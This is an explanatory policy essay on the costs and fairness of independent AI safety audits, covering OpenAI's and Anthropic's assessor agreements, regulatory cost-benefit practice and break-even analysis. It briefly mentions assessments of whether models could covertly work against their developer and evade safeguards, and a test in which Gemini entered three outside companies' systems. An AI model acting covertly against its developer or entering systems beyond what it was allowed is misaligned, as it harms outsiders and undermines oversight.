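The cost of openness became a public dispute in November 2026. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, these organisations could receive saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The actual terms differ considerably.

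| Assessor | Main task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves the staff whom assessors may speak to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The assessment covers only that run and is narrower than METR's own proposal |
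| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | The work lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

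Stricter rules apply to conversations with employees. If an employee outside the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

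OpenAI says it wants to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. It told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, said assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

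Critics replied that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate. thezvi welcomed the projects but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

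Three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, also criticised the terms. According to thezvi, the stated reason for their dismissal was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi warns that the dismissals, whether or not they were justified, could discourage other employees from speaking. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that assessors were still negotiating small improvements in access the week he left. Such negotiations also take up staff time on both sides.

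OpenAI's security concerns are plausible, given what happened to METR, but they explain some limits better than others. A list of approved contacts could stop staff from revealing unrelated secrets, though it also lets OpenAI choose whom assessors speak to. A better safeguard against leaks would be to let assessors speak to anyone and hold them to strict rules about what they publish.

Anthropic's terms suggest that wider access is feasible. The company gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally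 privileged information and model architecture details.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, because Anthropic has placed only METR in the highest of its three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Still, the top tier shows that one of OpenAI's direct competitors thought much broader access was worth the burden.

### Why fixed costs weigh on small developers

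Some costs of an audit don't depend on the size of the developer. An assessor has to learn how the systems work, prepare tests and write a report whether the developer has fifty customers or fifty million. These fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from a developer that earns less.

A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion, but 5% for one that brings in $100 million. If the smaller developer would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit, the audit would take half of that profit.

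One claim is that audits protect incumbents, the large companies that already lead the market, by keeping new companies out. Suppose a new company expects to earn $4 million a year before paying for an annual audit. If the audit costs $5 million, the company would lose $1 million a year, so it stays out. The incumbents pay for their own audits but face one fewer competitor, and their customers may pay higher prices. Large developers could therefore support strict rules even if the rules did little for safety.

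The argument is weaker for companies that build the most advanced models, because they often spend investors' money long before they have much revenue. If the developer with $100 million in revenue spends $1 billion a year on research and computing, the audit adds only 0.5% to its spending and is unlikely to make it abandon its plans. The same amount might well deter a company that adapts an existing model for hospitals or schools, because its other costs are much lower.

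The current system also concentrates on large developers, such as the four in METR's joint assessment. The concern about incumbents is therefore mainly about what would happen if governments made audits compulsory for all developers.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, take this risk seriously without rejecting regulation. They argue that policies on automated AI research should impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. They also want to avoid new regulatory bodies that could concentrate power in a few companies. They found 23 policies that they believe meet these and other criteria.

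### Ways to lighten the load

The simplest remedy is to exempt small companies. Illinois, for example, uses a revenue threshold of $500 million. For a company at that threshold, the hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue.

A sharp revenue threshold may discourage companies just below it from growing. A developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue but owes $5 million for an audit. A gradual charge would avoid this. The developer could pay 2% of its revenue above $500 million, up to the full price of the audit, and a common fund could pay the rest. The developer would owe $20,000 at $501 million and the full $5 million at $750 million.

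Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company with few customers could build a model that is very good at hacking. A revenue threshold would exempt that company from the audit, even though it only needed help paying for it. A law could instead use a model's capabilities to decide which developers need an audit and use their revenue to decide how much they pay.

Graded assurance levels adjust the depth of the audit instead. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit (AAL-1) to continuous verification that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors (AAL-4). If a basic audit cost $250,000 and the most demanding one cost $20 million, the developer with $100 million in revenue would pay 0.25% of it for the first and 20% for the second.

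It is hard to choose the right level of audit before anyone has examined the developer closely. A basic audit may miss evidence that a deeper one is needed, especially if the developer is hiding something. One option is to start with a cheap test of the model's dangerous capabilities and require a deeper audit if the result is worrying. Some low-risk companies would still pay for a deeper audit they did not need, and some dangerous ones would avoid it.

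Reusing evidence could help companies of any size. If three governments each required a $5 million audit, and $4 million of each audit went to collecting the same evidence, a developer would pay $15 million. If the governments accepted one set of evidence, the developer would pay $4 million once and $1 million for each government's remaining questions, or $7 million in total. For the small developer, the cost would fall from 15% of revenue to 7%.

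Organisations already reuse evidence about computer security. METR, for example, can show every developer it works with the same SOC 2 Type I certification, which records an outside examination of its security controls at one point in time. Certification doesn't guarantee good security in practice, as METR's two incidents show. Evidence about AI models also goes out of date quickly, so governments would need to agree on how long it remains valid.

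Assessors can reduce the risk of leaks by examining sensitive data on machines that the developer controls, as METR's researchers can do with their Anthropic laptops, instead of copying it to their own computers. Small assessors then don't need to build expensive secure facilities for every project. But the developer might be able to see which files assessors open and work out what they suspect. To prevent this, a contract could bar the developer from reading the assessors' activity logs except during a security investigation.

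### When a burden is unfair

A policy whose benefits exceed its costs can still treat somebody unfairly. Suppose an audit programme brings the public $100 million in benefits and costs developers $40 million, for a net gain of $60 million. The programme passes what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the test doesn't require them to do so.

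Suppose a total cost of $40 million is acceptable, but small developers, which create 5% of the risk, pay $30 million of it, while large developers, which create the other 95%, pay $10 million. Small developers then pay 75% of the bill for a problem they mostly didn't cause. A fairer rule would charge developers roughly in proportion to the risk they create. Nobody can measure that risk well, so the rule would be difficult to apply exactly, but charging by a rough measure based on models' capabilities would still be fairer than an equal fee.

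Some people would accept an unequal burden if there were no cheaper way to get the same protection. A small developer has a stronger complaint if it pays for three almost identical audits because governments failed to cooperate, or if its large competitors helped write the requirements.

Voluntary systems can be unfair to careful developers. A developer that agrees to be checked spends staff time, risks a leak and may face embarrassing findings, while one that refuses avoids all three. The more careful company therefore bears most of the burden, even though the careless one may be more dangerous. Fist and colleagues include avoiding this disadvantage among their criteria. Compulsory checks would spread the burden more evenly.

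Testing can also put outsiders at risk without their agreement, as it did the three companies whose systems Gemini entered. If a future test caused damage, the developer or assessor should compensate the victims, even if the test benefited society overall. An insurance requirement would ensure that the money was available.

Money can't make up for every burden. An employee who loses their job for speaking to an assessor may receive compensation, but if colleagues then stay silent, the public is less informed. A rule protecting employees who speak honestly to authorised assessors would place little burden on developers. It would need an exception for deliberate leaks to outsiders, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when the exception applies.

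## How do governments judge rules whose benefits have no number?

Governments faced this problem long before AI. A safety rule costs money for equipment and staff time, while its main benefit is preventing illness or accidents. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials try to express the costs and benefits in money and subtract the costs from the benefits. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) says that analysts in other countries treat the United States as the leader in this practice. But even American officials often can't put a monetary value on the benefits.

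### What US agencies must do

Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* describes an order by President Clinton that has required federal agencies since 1993 to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules, including benefits that are hard to quantify. A major rule is usually one that officials expect to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Twenty of the hypothetical $5 million audits in the last section would cost that much.

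The agency sends its draft rule and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA reviewers compare the analysis with OMB's guidance, Circular A-4. In a memo about the circular, OMB warned agencies that it could send back a rule with an inadequate analysis.

The version of Circular A-4 now in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but OMB withdrew the replacement in early 2025 and reinstated the old text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) supports an update, with some caveats, but the economist Donald Kenkel objected that the 2023 draft departed from standard practice in several areas, including its treatment of benefits and costs without a money value.

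Under the 2003 circular, an agency should put a money value on each effect where it can. Otherwise, it should count the effect in other units, such as illnesses prevented, or describe it in words if it can't be counted. When important benefits remain unvalued, OMB asks for a break-even analysis, which calculates how large they would have to be to cover the cost.

OMB also warns in the circular that calculating net benefits can mislead when important effects have no money value. Sinden finds the overall message mixed. In its own guidelines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells analysts to convey the full range of benefits but also to calculate net benefits when important benefits are missing.

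Even a benefit of known size can be hard to value if it lies far in the future. The circular requires agencies to discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year. Preventing $1 billion of damage 30 years from now is worth about $412 million today at 3% and $131 million at 7%.

### What the courts require

An agency must also follow the law that authorizes the rule, and that law may not require it to compare costs and benefits. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress told EPA to set air pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. The White House still requires that analysis, but it is separate from the rule's legal basis.

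The Supreme Court has not imposed a general requirement that agencies quantify benefits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), it ruled that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power plants, but it did not require a formal analysis in monetary terms. Sinden (2016) argues in *A “Cost-Benefit State”* that this case and two related ones changed the law less than many observers believed. In her view, the Court narrowed an earlier presumption against considering costs but did not abandon it.

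Some lower courts have been stricter. When the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, it allowed unquantified benefits only to "tip the balance in close cases". In 2011 another appeals court struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because it found the economic analysis inadequate. An agency that can't produce numbers therefore risks losing its rule in court, though the risk depends on the judges and the law it is applying.

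### How often the important benefits are missing

Sinden examined how often this problem arises in practice. She started with 52 analyses that EPA prepared for major rules between October 2002 and September 2015, and excluded seven that weren't comparable, including four for rules that loosened existing requirements. For the other 45, she recorded which benefits EPA left out and how it described them.

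In all 45 analyses, the EPA left several kinds of benefit without a money value, and in three it put no money value on any benefit. It called omitted benefits important, significant or substantial in 36 of the 45 (80%), though in nine of those 36 it hedged with words such as "potentially".

Fifteen of the rules were mainly meant to reduce hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and arsenic, but EPA did not estimate the value of those reductions for 13 of them. Nearly all the benefits it did value came from reductions in fine particles, a side effect of the same pollution controls.

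EPA never justified omitting a benefit by arguing that it could not, in principle, be given a monetary value. It cited missing data or methods, or a lack of time or money. This suggests that better research could fill some of the gaps. Sinden also discusses a study of 106 rules from across the federal government, in which Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner found that agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. Masur and Posner are more optimistic than Sinden and think agencies could often make reasonable estimates from their staff's experience.

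The 80% figure is good evidence that EPA's analyses were incomplete, but weaker evidence that the missing benefits were large, because an agency that wants to defend its rule has a reason to call them important.

Incomplete figures can still settle some cases. Let C be the cost of a rule, M the benefits with a money value and U the benefits without one. The rule is worth its cost if

M + U > C

If a rule's valued benefits exceed its costs, the rule passes whatever the size of its unmeasured benefits, provided those aren't negative. If the valued benefits are less than the costs, the answer depends on whether the unmeasured benefits are larger than the difference. Costs exceeded the valued benefits, or might have, in 15 of Sinden's 45 cases. EPA had called the unmeasured benefits important in eight of those 15, but it did a break-even analysis for only three of the eight.

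For AI testing, M may be close to zero, so the answer depends on U for almost any cost. U could also be negative, since tests have already harmed outsiders.

Sometimes the missing data become available only after a rule takes effect. Sinden gives the example of leaded petrol. Researchers could measure how badly it had harmed children only once EPA was phasing it out, because the phase-out gave them a comparison group. If EPA had needed full numbers first, it might never have acted. Once in place, AI testing could also produce some evidence of its value, such as a record of flaws that developers had missed, but it is unlikely to produce such a clean comparison.

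### The dispute over financial regulation

Financial regulation resembles AI testing more closely than air pollution regulation does, because the worst events are rare and companies change their behaviour in response to the rules. John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, examined six financial rules in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), including requirements for banks to hold more capital. He concluded that nobody could yet produce precise and reliable estimates for such rules. Finance affects the whole economy, so the effects of a rule are hard to trace. People in finance react to regulation, and the relationships between financial variables change over time, so old data can mislead. Coates objected to presenting guesses as measurements and to having courts require such estimates, though not to thinking carefully about costs and benefits.

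Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, made a deeper objection in *The Empty Call for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Financial Regulation* (2014). He argued that the method suits systems that stay much the same, or change predictably, when a government regulates them. But a financial rule helps create the system the analyst is trying to measure. If a rule makes one kind of loan expensive, banks may invent another kind, and the analyst can no longer use prices from the old market to estimate what the rule will cost or prevent.

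Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends cost-benefit analysis in finance. He argues that other regulators also lack important data, and that a regulator who refuses to estimate costs and benefits must still decide whether to act. In his wider work on missing numbers, as Sinden describes it, he argues that break-even analysis helps even when it can't settle the matter, because it shows what information is missing. He admits that without some relevant data, the analysis may be little better than a hunch.

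Gordon's objection applies strongly to AI. Developers change their models and safeguards in response to tests, and a test can become outdated within months, as AISI's Zero Energy did. A single figure for the net benefit of AI testing would deserve little trust. But Sunstein is right that governments have to choose anyway, and some figures, such as the saving from a shared facility, don't depend on knowing the benefit of testing.

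Another response is to exempt whole fields. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) presents an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center for exempting rules on taxes and government payments. An exemption removes a misleading calculation, but it may also remove the pressure to report the costs.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposed AI Act in April 2021. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that the supplier of a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, that is about 5% to 9% of the system's price.

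The Commission mostly described the benefits in words. It expected fewer threats to safety and fundamental rights, more public trust in AI and clearer law for businesses. It did not estimate how many injuries or cases of discrimination the Act would prevent, or what preventing them would be worth.

The Commission's internal reviewers asked it to justify its conclusion that the unquantified benefits to businesses outweighed the quantified costs, especially as businesses seemed to disagree. They also pointed out that the supporting economic study had not modelled the policy options as the Commission described them.

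The cost figures were disputed too. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported that a study for the Commission had put compliance costs at 17% of total AI investment costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to produce a much more alarming total in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021). CEPS (2021), a research centre that co-wrote the study, replied that the think tank had wrongly applied an upper estimate to all AI investment. The study had assumed only 10% of AI systems would bear the compliance costs, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. If a 17% cost fell on 10% of investment, the average across all AI investment would be 1.7%.

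The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures that companies use to show they follow the rules. These can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Ben Mueller's estimate for the think tank included this cost, but Commission staff left it out because they believed most AI companies already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Commission was right to exclude costs that companies would bear anyway, but if many small companies had no such system, its estimate understated the cost of the Act.

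Neither side put a number on some of the costs. The Center for Data Innovation left deterred investment and slower adoption of digital technology out of its cost estimate because it couldn't quantify them.

### California's privacy rules

California came closer to putting a price on avoided harm. Its privacy agency commissioned an economic assessment of rules requiring some businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess the risks of how they use personal data. The 2024 assessment estimated that the full package, which also included rules on automated decisions, would directly cost Californian businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency narrowed the package in 2025 and cut its estimate to about $1.2 billion.

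The original assessment also included a money value for preventing cybercrime, which rose from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036. It included no money value for other benefits, such as greater privacy and more control over personal data.

The benefit would have to grow by about 52% a year to rise from $1.5 billion to $66.3 billion in nine years. Small changes in assumptions about the growth of cybercrime or the effectiveness of audits would greatly change the 2036 figure. But a rough number can still be useful. If the rules prevented only a tenth as much crime as the economists expected, the benefit in 2036 would be $6.6 billion, still more than the whole first-year cost, though in 2027 it would be only $150 million.

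The economists could attempt this because cybercrime is common and many victims report their losses. An analyst can start from existing losses and estimate what share audits might prevent. Analysts could use the same approach to judge AI testing for frequent harms, such as fraud with AI tools, but there is no record of annual losses from AI catastrophes.

### The 2026 audit laws

No one appears to have published a comparable analysis of the costs and benefits to society of the new state laws on auditing AI developers, including the Illinois law and California's AB 1405 and SB 813.

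US requirements for cost-benefit analysis mainly apply to agencies that write regulations, not to legislatures that pass laws. When legislators consider a bill, their staff usually estimate its cost to the state budget. That estimate would include the salaries of the people running California's register of auditors, but not the developers' costs or any harm the audits prevent.

California may still produce a fuller analysis, because state agencies must assess the economic effects of regulations that would have an impact of more than $50 million in a year. If an agency required audits costing $5 million each, 11 audits a year would pass that threshold. But the legislature has already decided to create the system, so the analysis could influence only the details.

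### Figures on one side, prose on the other

Suppose a testing programme costs $40 million a year and saves $5 million by replacing duplicate tests. It may also prevent serious harm, which officials describe in two paragraphs of text. The summary table shows a net loss of $35 million, and a minister who reads only the table will treat the prevented harm as worth nothing.

Sinden calls this mistake "false formality," in which a calculation looks complete but leaves out something important. OMB made it on a much larger scale in a 2014 report. It put the annual net benefits of federal rules from President Obama's first term at $200 billion, then cautioned several pages later that the underlying figures were incomplete.

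Officials can also create the imbalance by dropping a benefit estimate they already have. In January 2026, EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone but would still estimate the cost to businesses (Associated Press, *EPA says it will stop calculating health care savings from key air*, 2026). Under President Biden, EPA had estimated that each dollar spent on reducing fine particles could bring up to $77 in health benefits.

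EPA argued that its earlier figures had made the benefits look more certain than they were. It promised to keep measuring emissions and denied that it was ignoring human health. Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026) objects that EPA's methods already accounted for uncertainty and that the agency later applied its new approach to other pollutants.

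A range of values would address the reasonable concern about false precision without leaving the benefits out. Costs are uncertain too, and EPA kept estimating them. EPA had already made a similar change in 2017, when it reclassified previously quantified benefits of a wetlands rule as unquantifiable. This cut the estimated benefits by 85% to 90%, to below the rule's cost, even though the wetlands were as valuable as before.

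### When missing numbers excuse weak rules

Giving unquantified benefits more weight creates the opposite problem, because officials can claim them for almost any rule. They can cite "greater public trust" and "a lower risk of catastrophe" for a superficial audit as easily as for a thorough one. If they can always say that unmeasured benefits justify the cost, they can defend any audit, however expensive or poor.

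Officials may also be more generous to rules they like. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argues that OIRA has often used break-even analysis to relax the test for rules on terrorism and transport safety, but has rarely done so for environmental rules. Another scholar, Arden Rowell, would leave benefits that can't be priced even in principle out of the calculation and let agencies consider them separately. This avoids putting invented values into the calculation, but it works only if decision-makers give the separate discussion real weight.

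Describing benefits in prose is especially unhelpful for choosing how strict a rule should be. The hypothetical $250,000 and $20 million audits from the last section might both "reduce the risk of catastrophe", but that phrase doesn't show whether the deeper audit reduces it by enough to justify another $19.75 million. An official who wants to save money can choose the cheaper audit and claim the same benefit.

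Sinden suggests reconsidering standards that don't require a full comparison of costs and benefits. Under a feasibility standard, for example, a regulator requires as much protection as an industry can reasonably achieve. For AI, this might mean the most thorough audit that developers could undergo without serious disruption. Nobody would need to estimate the harm avoided, but the rule could demand too much where the danger was small, or too little where the danger was great and developers found precautions difficult.

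Agencies can also describe benefits more specifically. For example, an agency could replace "The audit improves safety", which is almost impossible to disprove, with "The audit will find dangerous hacking abilities that the developer's own tests miss", which people can check after a year or two. If the audits found nothing new, even when assessors knew there were flaws to find, officials would have a reason to change or abolish the audits.

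## How much harm must be prevented for the cost to be worth it?

Break-even analysis starts from the cost of a policy and works out the benefit needed to cover it. People then have to judge only whether the actual benefit is likely to be above or below that figure. This is easier than estimating the benefit itself, though for AI testing it can still be very hard.

### The formula

Let C be the annual cost of a testing system, including burdens such as delayed releases as well as fees. Let p be the probability that a harmful event happens in a given year without the system, L the loss if it happens, and r the share of that risk that the system removes. Without the system, the expected loss (the average over many years) is p × L a year. The system pays if

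r × p × L > C

Dividing both sides by p × L gives the share of the risk that it has to remove:

r > C / (p × L)

In an invented example, a system costs $300 million a year, and the event it is meant to prevent would cause a loss of $50 billion. If the annual probability of the event, p, is 2%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the system has to remove 30% of the risk to justify its cost. If p is 0.2%, the expected loss is only $100 million a year, and the required share is 300%. No system can remove more than 100% of a risk, so this one can't justify its cost, however good its tests are. But if the loss were $1 trillion and p were still 0.2%, the required share would be 15%.

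| Annual probability | Required share if the loss is $50 billion | Required share if the loss is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 0.2% | 300% | 15% |
| 0.02% | 3,000% | 150% |

Doubling p or L reduces the required share as much as halving C does, so the answer depends mostly on the least certain figures. Officials may know the cost to within a factor of two, but estimates of p and L could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the cost were $150 million instead of $300 million, the 300% in the table would become 150%, which is still impossible. Across the table, the required share varies by a factor of 2,000 even though the cost stays the same.

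Agencies often express the result as a number of years. Dividing $50 billion by $300 million gives about 167, so the system is worth its cost if it prevents one such event every 167 years on average. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) lists several US rules that agencies have analysed this way. For example, the Coast Guard expected a rule on identity card readers to cost $26.5 million a year and put the cost of an average terrorist attack at about $3.5 billion. It concluded that the rule would be worthwhile if it prevented one attack every 130.9 years, a figure far more precise than anyone's knowledge of terrorism.

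### Counting only the additional effect

Developers test their own models, so p must be the probability that remains after those tests, and r the share of that remaining risk that the shared system removes. Suppose the annual probability of the $50 billion event would be 5% with no testing. Developers' own tests cut it to 2%, and the shared system cuts it to 1.4%. The shared system therefore removes 0.6 percentage points, or 30% of the remaining risk, which is worth $300 million a year and exactly covers the cost. If supporters credited the system with the whole fall from 5% to 1.4%, they would claim a benefit of $1.8 billion a year, six times the true figure.

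A share of 30% is harder to reach than it may sound, because four steps have to succeed. Assessors have to examine the dangerous model and find the problem, the developer has to act, and the remedy has to work. If these steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, each must succeed about 74% of the time, because 0.74⁴ is about 0.30. Participation also limits r. If developers outside the system create half of the risk, even perfect tests can't remove more than half of the total unless those developers also become safer.

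Any harm the tests cause adds to the amount of harm the system must prevent. If accidents like the one in AISI's cyber evaluation cost $100 million a year on average, the system would have to prevent $400 million of harm, and the required share would rise from 30% to 40%.

The threshold can be easier to reach if the system also prevents more frequent harms. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs $2 billion a year, and the system prevents 5% of it, worth $100 million. Preventing the rare event then has to cover only the remaining $200 million of the system's cost, so the required share falls to 20%.

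### Sunstein's defence

Sunstein argues that officials weigh money against other values whether they admit it or not. A department that spends $200 million on cleaner water has implicitly judged that the improvement is worth at least that much. Break-even analysis requires officials to state that judgement so that others can examine it.

Suppose the $200 million would slightly improve 20 small bodies of water that have little value for recreation. That is $10 million each, which Sunstein thinks would be hard to defend. If the rule substantially improved 200,000 bodies of water, some of them very large, the cost would be $1,000 each, and he thinks the agency might well go ahead. Neither judgment requires knowing exactly what clean water is worth.

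Sunstein thinks break-even analysis works best when officials can put a lower or upper bound on a rule's benefit. They can approve the rule if the lower bound is above the cost, and reject it if the upper bound is below the cost. In 2012, the US Justice Department estimated that its rules against sexual abuse in prisons would cost $468.5 million a year. It valued preventing the most serious abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for each adult victim. On its figures, the rules would break even if they protected 1,671 people a year, less than 1% of the victims. Sunstein broadly approved, but he said the department should have explained why it expected to protect at least that many.

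When officials can't find a bound directly, he suggests comparing the benefit with one that already has an accepted value. At the time, US agencies valued preventing one expected death at about $9 million, and he argues that preventing a nonfatal injury should be worth less.

Sunstein's example of a rule to prevent financial crises is closer to AI testing. The rule might cost anywhere from $300 million to $5 billion. A crisis might cost $150 billion or, by some analysts' estimates, as much as $51 trillion. With the highest cost and the smallest loss, the rule has to reduce the probability of a crisis by one in thirty, or about 3.3 percentage points, to justify its cost. Sunstein admits that this seems high for a single rule. With the lowest cost and the largest loss, a reduction of about one in 170,000 would be enough.

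If officials can't narrow such a range, Sunstein says they can still offer a "conditional justification", which states what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost. Others can then challenge those assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in. Even when this doesn't settle the matter, he rejects a general presumption against acting before the benefits are proven, since people can reasonably buy insurance without knowing the odds.

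### Farber's objections

Officials use break-even analysis because they can't estimate a risk. In *Breaking Bad?*, Daniel Farber (2014), a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that they can then say reliably how high or low the risk might be, and asks what justifies a verdict if they can't. He points out that agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists might fly passenger jets into buildings, that a deep-water oil rig might have a massive blowout, and that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown.

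Farber suggests several reasons for such failures. Members of a group may discourage dissent or look only for evidence that supports their view. An agency that has approved many similar projects without a disaster may also come to treat a small risk as no risk. A regulator that has watched developers release dozens of AI models without a catastrophe could easily do the same.

In all these examples, officials underestimated a danger, so the examples give more reason to distrust a rejection based on an upper bound than an approval based on a lower one. A lower bound based on fraud that happens every year is also safer than an upper bound on a disaster that has never happened.

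Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefit will probably exceed the cost. Suppose a system costs $300 million and has a 95% chance of preventing $100 million of harm and a 5% chance of preventing $10 billion. It will probably prevent less harm than it costs, but its expected benefit is $595 million, almost twice the cost. The break-even formula gives the right answer here only if people use the average loss rather than the most likely one.

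He is also sceptical of comparisons. The $9 million figure comes from the extra pay that workers demand for riskier jobs. The value of protecting a sea otter depends on things like tourism, ecology and people's concern for animals. Comparing the two, he says, is like comparing the weight of an apple with the colour of an orange. An official who valued a loss of control over AI by comparing it with a financial crisis would face a similar problem.

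The wording of the question can also affect people's answers, even when the total sum is the same. In Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits*, Farber imagines a project that would bring a net benefit of $5 million but kill a thousand sea otters. Officials can ask whether an otter is worth $5,000, or whether each of ten million people would give up 50 cents to save all the otters.

Sunstein shares this concern. The Justice Department calculated that making certain toilets accessible would be worthwhile if disabled people valued the improvement at about $2.20 a visit. He pointed out that an employee might make 600 visits a year, so even $2 a visit comes to $1,200. Supporters of AI testing could likewise describe a $300 million system as costing 30 cents for each of a billion users, but dividing the cost this way doesn't make the system more effective.

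Break-even analysis can also mislead by turning a choice between many options into a yes-or-no question. The prison rules passed the test so easily that several commenters asked for stricter ones. The Justice Department refused, for reasons that Farber considers dubious. The test can also lead officials to spend too much. Suppose the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A $100 million testing system would remove 25% of the risk, and a $300 million system would remove 35%. The larger system passes the break-even test, with a net benefit of $50 million. But the smaller one has a net benefit of $150 million, because the last $200 million of spending buys only $100 million of protection. Officials should run the test on each increase in spending as well as on the total.

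More broadly, Farber worries that the numbers can make a political choice look technical. If the evidence allows either answer, he would rather officials relied openly on the priorities in the law or on the policies of elected leaders. He also notes that Sunstein offers no experiments or follow-up studies showing that officials make better decisions with break-even analysis. But Farber calls his conclusions tentative and accepts that the method can sometimes help.

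### How many terrorist attacks would have to be prevented?

Counter-terrorism has the same problem as AI testing, because its main benefit is attacks that don't happen. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) examines the increase in US domestic counter-terrorism spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Mueller and Stewart put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that older security measures and a more vigilant public would have removed 45% of the risk anyway, and that the new spending removed another 50%.

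Both percentages are shares of the risk that would exist with no security. The new spending is therefore generously assumed to remove 50 of the remaining 55 percentage points, or about 91% of the risk that was left.

Mueller and Stewart count attacks per year instead of using an annual probability. If N attacks a year would happen with no security, the spending pays when r × N × L exceeds C. For attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, with a loss of about $500 million each, this gives

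N = $75 billion / (0.5 × $500 million) = 300

The new spending would have to prevent half of these, or 150 a year. The table gives the results for larger attacks.

| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed with no security | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
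| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 2.7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years |

Mueller and Stewart then asked whether so many attacks were likely. They found 54 cases since September 2001 in which Islamist terrorists had planned or committed violence in the United States. These terrorists killed 19 people in 12 years, and few of the plots seemed capable of causing $500 million in damage. Officials sometimes claimed to have stopped other plots in secret, but Mueller and Stewart doubted this because police usually publicised their successes. The journalist Dana Priest asked officials for even general descriptions of such plots and received none. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in spending had probably been too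 large.

The 54 cases are better evidence than the 19 deaths because they include plots that the police stopped. A later calculation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relies on deaths alone. It finds that, to be worth its cost, US counter-terrorism spending would need to have saved 1,097 times as many people as terrorists killed on US soil from 2002 to 2017. But we can't tell from the 172 deaths in that period how many people would have died without the spending.

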